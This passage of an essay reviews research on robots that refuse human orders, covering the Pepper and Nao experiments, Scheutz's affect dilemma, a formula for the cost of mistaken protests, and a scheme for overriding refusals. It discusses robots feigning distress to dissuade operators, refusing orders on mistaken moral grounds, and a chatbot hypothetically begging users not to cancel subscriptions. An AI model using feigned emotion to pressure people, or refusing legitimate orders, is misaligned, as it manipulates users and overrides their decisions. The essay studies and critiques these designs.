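The tower robot appealed to sympathy and never told people that they were doing wrong. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) studied robots that do, by refusing requests on moral grounds. They started from politeness theory, in which "face" is the public self-image that people want to protect. A moral refusal threatens the other person's face because it expresses disapproval of what they want. They predicted that the best refusal would threaten face in proportion to how bad the request was.

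Fifty-eight people in the United States watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks the robot either for a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot responds to either request with a mild question or a rebuke. For the wallet, the question is "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?" and the rebuke is "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant watched all four combinations of request and response.

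Viewers thought the rebuke was much too harsh for someone who only wanted a hint, and this was the only combination that clearly made them like the robot less. There was weaker evidence that they thought the mild question was not harsh enough for the student who wanted to look in the wallet. Jackson and colleagues advised designers to err on the gentle side.

The reply affected what viewers thought of the robot, but not how serious they thought the request was or whether they thought the robot should be allowed to comply. The viewers had not made the request themselves, so the study can't show whether a rebuke or a question is more likely to make someone withdraw a request. The tower script might not suit such requests, because the robot always gave in at the fourth order. Jackson and colleagues pointed out that protest and distress of the kind Briggs and Scheutz used are not enough when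 a robot must never comply.

The ratings in *When Robots Say No* suggest that people also accept a refusal that shows concern or offers an alternative. Fifty-four people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, read ten scenarios in which someone gives a robot a risky order, such as carrying a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either obeyed, refused and expressed worry, or refused and offered a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 for the robot that obeyed, 6.11 for the one that expressed worry and 6.20 for the one that offered an alternative. Participants rated the worried robot the most empathic and the robot that offered an alternative the safest.

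The robot that expressed worry therefore earned no more trust than the one that suggested an alternative. But the orders were plainly dangerous, and every robot that refused also expressed worry or suggested an alternative. People may have trusted both robots simply because they refused. As with the tower experiments, testing this would require a robot that refuses without adding anything.

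## Whether robots should use displays of distress

Briggs and Scheutz proposed displays of distress for cases in which an operator can override a robot's refusal. The operator's own reluctance may then be the last safeguard against harm. Unlike physical resistance, a plea leaves the decision with the human. Briggs and Scheutz also warned that people could build robots that use the same influence for unethical ends.

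### Upset users and one-way bonds

The most immediate danger is that the display upsets people. If people's discomfort affects their decision as little as the tower experiments suggested, a milder display might dissuade as many people and upset fewer.

Emotional attachment to a robot takes longer to do harm. Scheutz, who had already written a book chapter on one-way emotional bonds, argues in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents* (2012) that human emotional responses evolved for relationships in which both sides give something, and that a robot can trigger them without giving anything back. This can happen without anyone intending it, even with a Roomba. Briggs and Scheutz described the harm as the loss of time, energy and attention that a person might otherwise have given to someone able to feel. They worried especially about lonely people, who are more inclined to see human qualities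 in things and might withdraw further from human company. In *Scientific American* they added that a company might exploit a robot's relationship with its owner to sell products.

Ten years later, Scheutz was still concerned about these bonds. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, lists them among the risks of attachment, along with deception and subconscious influence. But it also describes benefits of attachment, and recommends rethinking people's relationships with social robots in a way that keeps those benefits.

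Someone might also come to give a robot's apparent interests as much weight as those of a person or an animal. Briggs and Scheutz noted that some authors doubt this would happen in the extreme case of choosing between saving a human and a robot. They thought the danger lay in the future, when robots can behave like people in many more situations.

They left roboticists to weigh the harm that simulated feelings could prevent against the harm they could cause through upset and attachment. The balance depends heavily on the setting. A military robot that protests once a year to an operator who barely knows it is unlikely to create attachment, and its protest might prevent something grave. A household companion that sobs whenever its owner overrules it would probably do more harm and prevent less. The tower task measured only the upset, because sparing some cans prevents no harm and each participant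 met the robot only once.

### Simulated and genuine feelings

Briggs and Scheutz thought the test would be simpler if robots displayed only feelings they actually had, but they did not expect this to be possible soon. Scheutz had already described the trouble it would cause, which he called the affect dilemma ("affect" covers emotions, moods and related states).

- **The robot shows no feeling.** People take this as indifference. An elderly woman in pain whom a robot helps out of bed may conclude that it doesn't care about her.
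- **The robot fakes feeling.** If it does so badly, the interaction goes wrong and may hurt the person. If it does so well, it can exploit the person's emotions at no emotional risk to itself, and one-way bonds form.
- **The robot has feelings.** If they differ from human ones, the two sides may misread and hurt each other. If they are like human ones, someone has built a machine that can suffer.

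Scheutz considers giving robots genuine feelings the lesser evil. A robot that could be hurt, for instance by unrequited love, would at least make a two-way relationship possible. He accepts that this would reduce human suffering by creating machines that might suffer instead.

That trade would be hard to defend in the tower task. A robot that really was upset about its tower would be protesting honestly, but about half the participants would have made it suffer over a tower of cans. A robot with real feelings might also be upset about the wrong thing, since Scheutz himself says that affect is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical decisions.

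Users would also find it hard to tell the two kinds of robot apart. Scheutz treats affect as a way of controlling behaviour that involves "desire-like" states, which dispose an agent to change the world to fit them. The Nao's sobbing came from a script and a hidden experimenter, but a listener could not tell that from the sobbing alone. Scheutz gives a simpler example of two robots that follow walls. One has a component for following walls, while the other follows them only because it moves forward and turns away from obstacles. They behave identically, and the difference would appear only if someone altered their programming.

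### Overselling by behaviour

In his 2015 position paper, Briggs asked what leads people to credit robots with capacities they lack. He argued that robots' behaviour may do more harm than their looks, which had been the focus of much of the debate about regulation. A robot's looks create expectations that its behaviour then confirms or disappoints. If a human-looking robot turns out to be socially inept, the user is disappointed, but the harm is mild and short-lived. A robot that behaves convincingly can sustain the false impression while the user invests more and more time and emotion in the robot. Guidelines that covered only appearance would not address this risk.

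His argument about consequences is more convincing than his evidence that behaviour matters more than looks, which comes from the inconclusive comparison of the Nao and the Create. The argument also applies to the tower robots. The Nao said that it was proud and had worked hard, and a plain box with a loudspeaker would have misled people just as much by saying the same thing.

### When the protest is wrong

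The main objection to these displays is that a plea may move people whether or not there is a good reason for it. The tower experiments did not test this. Briggs and Scheutz called the tower protest justified, at least in the sense that it was coherent. They also considered a robot that sees an ethical problem where there is none, and one that reaches the right conclusion by reasoning that people find strange, so they think its protest is mistaken.

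A variation the researchers proposed for another purpose would help here. To see whether people would suspect remote control, they considered covering the robot's eyes while another robot built the tower, then having the first robot protest even though it had no obvious way of detecting what it was objecting to.

The closest evidence is the experiment at Duisburg-Essen, in which some people left a robot on after it falsely claimed to be afraid. A false reason can evidently persuade some people when they lose nothing by complying.

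The tower robot followed a script and did no moral reasoning. Briggs and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that a real robot would first need a way to tell whether an order is unethical. It would sometimes be wrong, and the more persuasive it was, the more often people would abandon orders that should have been carried out.

A simple formula adds this cost to the test that Briggs and Scheutz proposed. Suppose that a share *q* of the orders a robot protests are really harmful, and that its plea dissuades the same share *d* of people whether the order is harmful or not. Let *H* be the harm averted when someone drops a harmful order, *L* the loss when someone drops a legitimate one, and *D* the average cost of a display in upset and attachment. The display does more good than harm if

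*d* × [*qH* − (1 − *q*)*L*] > *D*

If *D* is negligible, the condition becomes *q* > *L* / (*H* + *L*). When a harmful order would do ten times as much damage as dropping a legitimate one, the robot has to be right in more than one protest in eleven. When the two are equally bad, it has to be right more than half the time. Below the threshold, a more persuasive robot does more harm. The formula assumes that people give way to unjustified protests as readily as to justified ones. If people could tell the difference, the robot could be wrong more often and still do more good than harm.

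In *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) worked separately on how a robot could decide which commands to reject. Their robot checks whether it knows how to do what the person wants, is physically able to do it, can do it now, is obliged to by its social role, and would violate a norm by doing it. It adopts the goal if it is obliged to and no rule permits it to refrain.

Briggs and Scheutz also asked whose ethics a robot should apply. It might learn several moral viewpoints and avoid anything that any of them condemns, or it might offer a moral justification for controversial decisions. Designers could also restrict such robots to fields where nearly everyone accepts the same rules, perhaps including warfare, which is governed by the laws of war. A robot that took the first approach would object often, and if it sobbed each time, it would put emotional pressure on people over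 scruples they may have good reason not to share.

### Reasons without feigned distress

A robot could instead state its reason for objecting. In the 2015 demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a person told a Nao at the edge of a table to walk forward. It replied that there was no support ahead and, when the person repeated the order, that walking forward was unsafe. The person promised to catch it, and it walked. The robot didn't need to act frightened, and its stated objection was easier to answer than sobbing would have been. But it took the promise on trust. In Scientific American, Briggs and Scheutz called the robot "credulous" and said that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall.

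It is unclear whether plain reasons would dissuade as many people as distress does, because none of the tower experiments removed the distress display. Scheutz describes earlier experiments in which robots working with people could refuse orders that did not advance the team's goals. People accepted the refusals partly because the robots gave reasons and partly because the robots' voices expressed emotion, so feigned emotion may add to the effect of reasons. Briggs and Scheutz proposed comparing emotional protests with matter-of-fact ones, such as "It is unethical to destroy another agent's property."

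Telling an operator a reason they already know adds nothing. A display of distress may still help if the operator has pushed that reason aside and is not quite comfortable about doing so.

### Who may override a refusal

Work on robot refusal suggests another way to make such a person hesitate. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should justify every refusal and that people should make the final decision in some cases but not all. The table uses their examples.

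| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | Making a sandwich when there is no food in the house | No |
| Danger to the user | Risky surgery that the surgeon thinks necessary | Yes |
| Danger to others nearby | An industrial robot working close to people | No |
| Damage to the machine | Driving a robot taxi off-road | In an emergency |
| The order is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Sending phishing emails; making an illegal U-turn | Yes |
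| Inefficiency | Cleaning a spill that is another robot's job | In an emergency |

The scheme is still a sketch, and it isn't quite consistent about danger to the user. Slavkovik and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that a blind person should not be able to make a robot guide dog cross in front of a car running a red light.

Slavkovik and colleagues do not discuss emotional displays, but their scheme leaves fewer situations in which a robot would need them. A robot has no need to plead about danger to bystanders if nobody can override its refusal. Pleading could still matter for unethical and illegal orders, which a user can force through. But the researchers want the user to first argue the matter out with the machine, understand which norm the order breaks, and accept liability. Liability gives the user a reason to hesitate without the robot having to feign distress. It would do little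 to deter someone who does not expect to be caught, though, and the scheme would apparently let a user who accepted liability order an assistant to send phishing emails.

### Distress that nobody scripted

People may see distress in a robot even if its designers leave out the sobbing. In Oberlender and Erel's study, students described an industrial arm as dying, although it had no face or voice and they had spent only about two minutes with it. One said that it "looked helpless". The students had already pressed the switch when they saw this, so the study can't show whether the sight would have stopped them. It does support Scheutz's point that people find meaning in a robot's behaviour even when its designers intended none.

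Oberlender and Erel recommend designing a gentler shutdown, such as having the arm slowly fold itself up. But students rated the folding arm as more alive (3.09 against 2.68 on a five-point scale) and more intelligent (3.61 against 3.05). A movement that spares people's feelings may therefore also encourage the kind of impression that leads to one-way bonds. Like the tower experiments, the study took place in a single session, so it can't show whether this happens. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024), which advises France's national research centre, has called for large, long-term studies of how people's relationships with robots affect their attachment and their freedom to decide for themselves.

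### From a robot to a chatbot

The results of the tower experiments may not apply to companion chatbots, which have no body and can only write that they are hurt. The written protest suggests that an appeal can work without a voice, but the people who read it had a robot kneeling in front of them.

In other ways a chatbot may have more influence. Someone may talk to it every day for months, and one-way bonds grow through that kind of contact. Briggs's argument about overselling applies fully to a chatbot, because people know it almost entirely by its behaviour. Its appeals may also serve a different purpose. If a chatbot begged a user not to cancel a subscription, the plea would protect the company's income without preventing harm to anyone. It would fail Briggs and Scheutz's test even if it upset the user only slightly.
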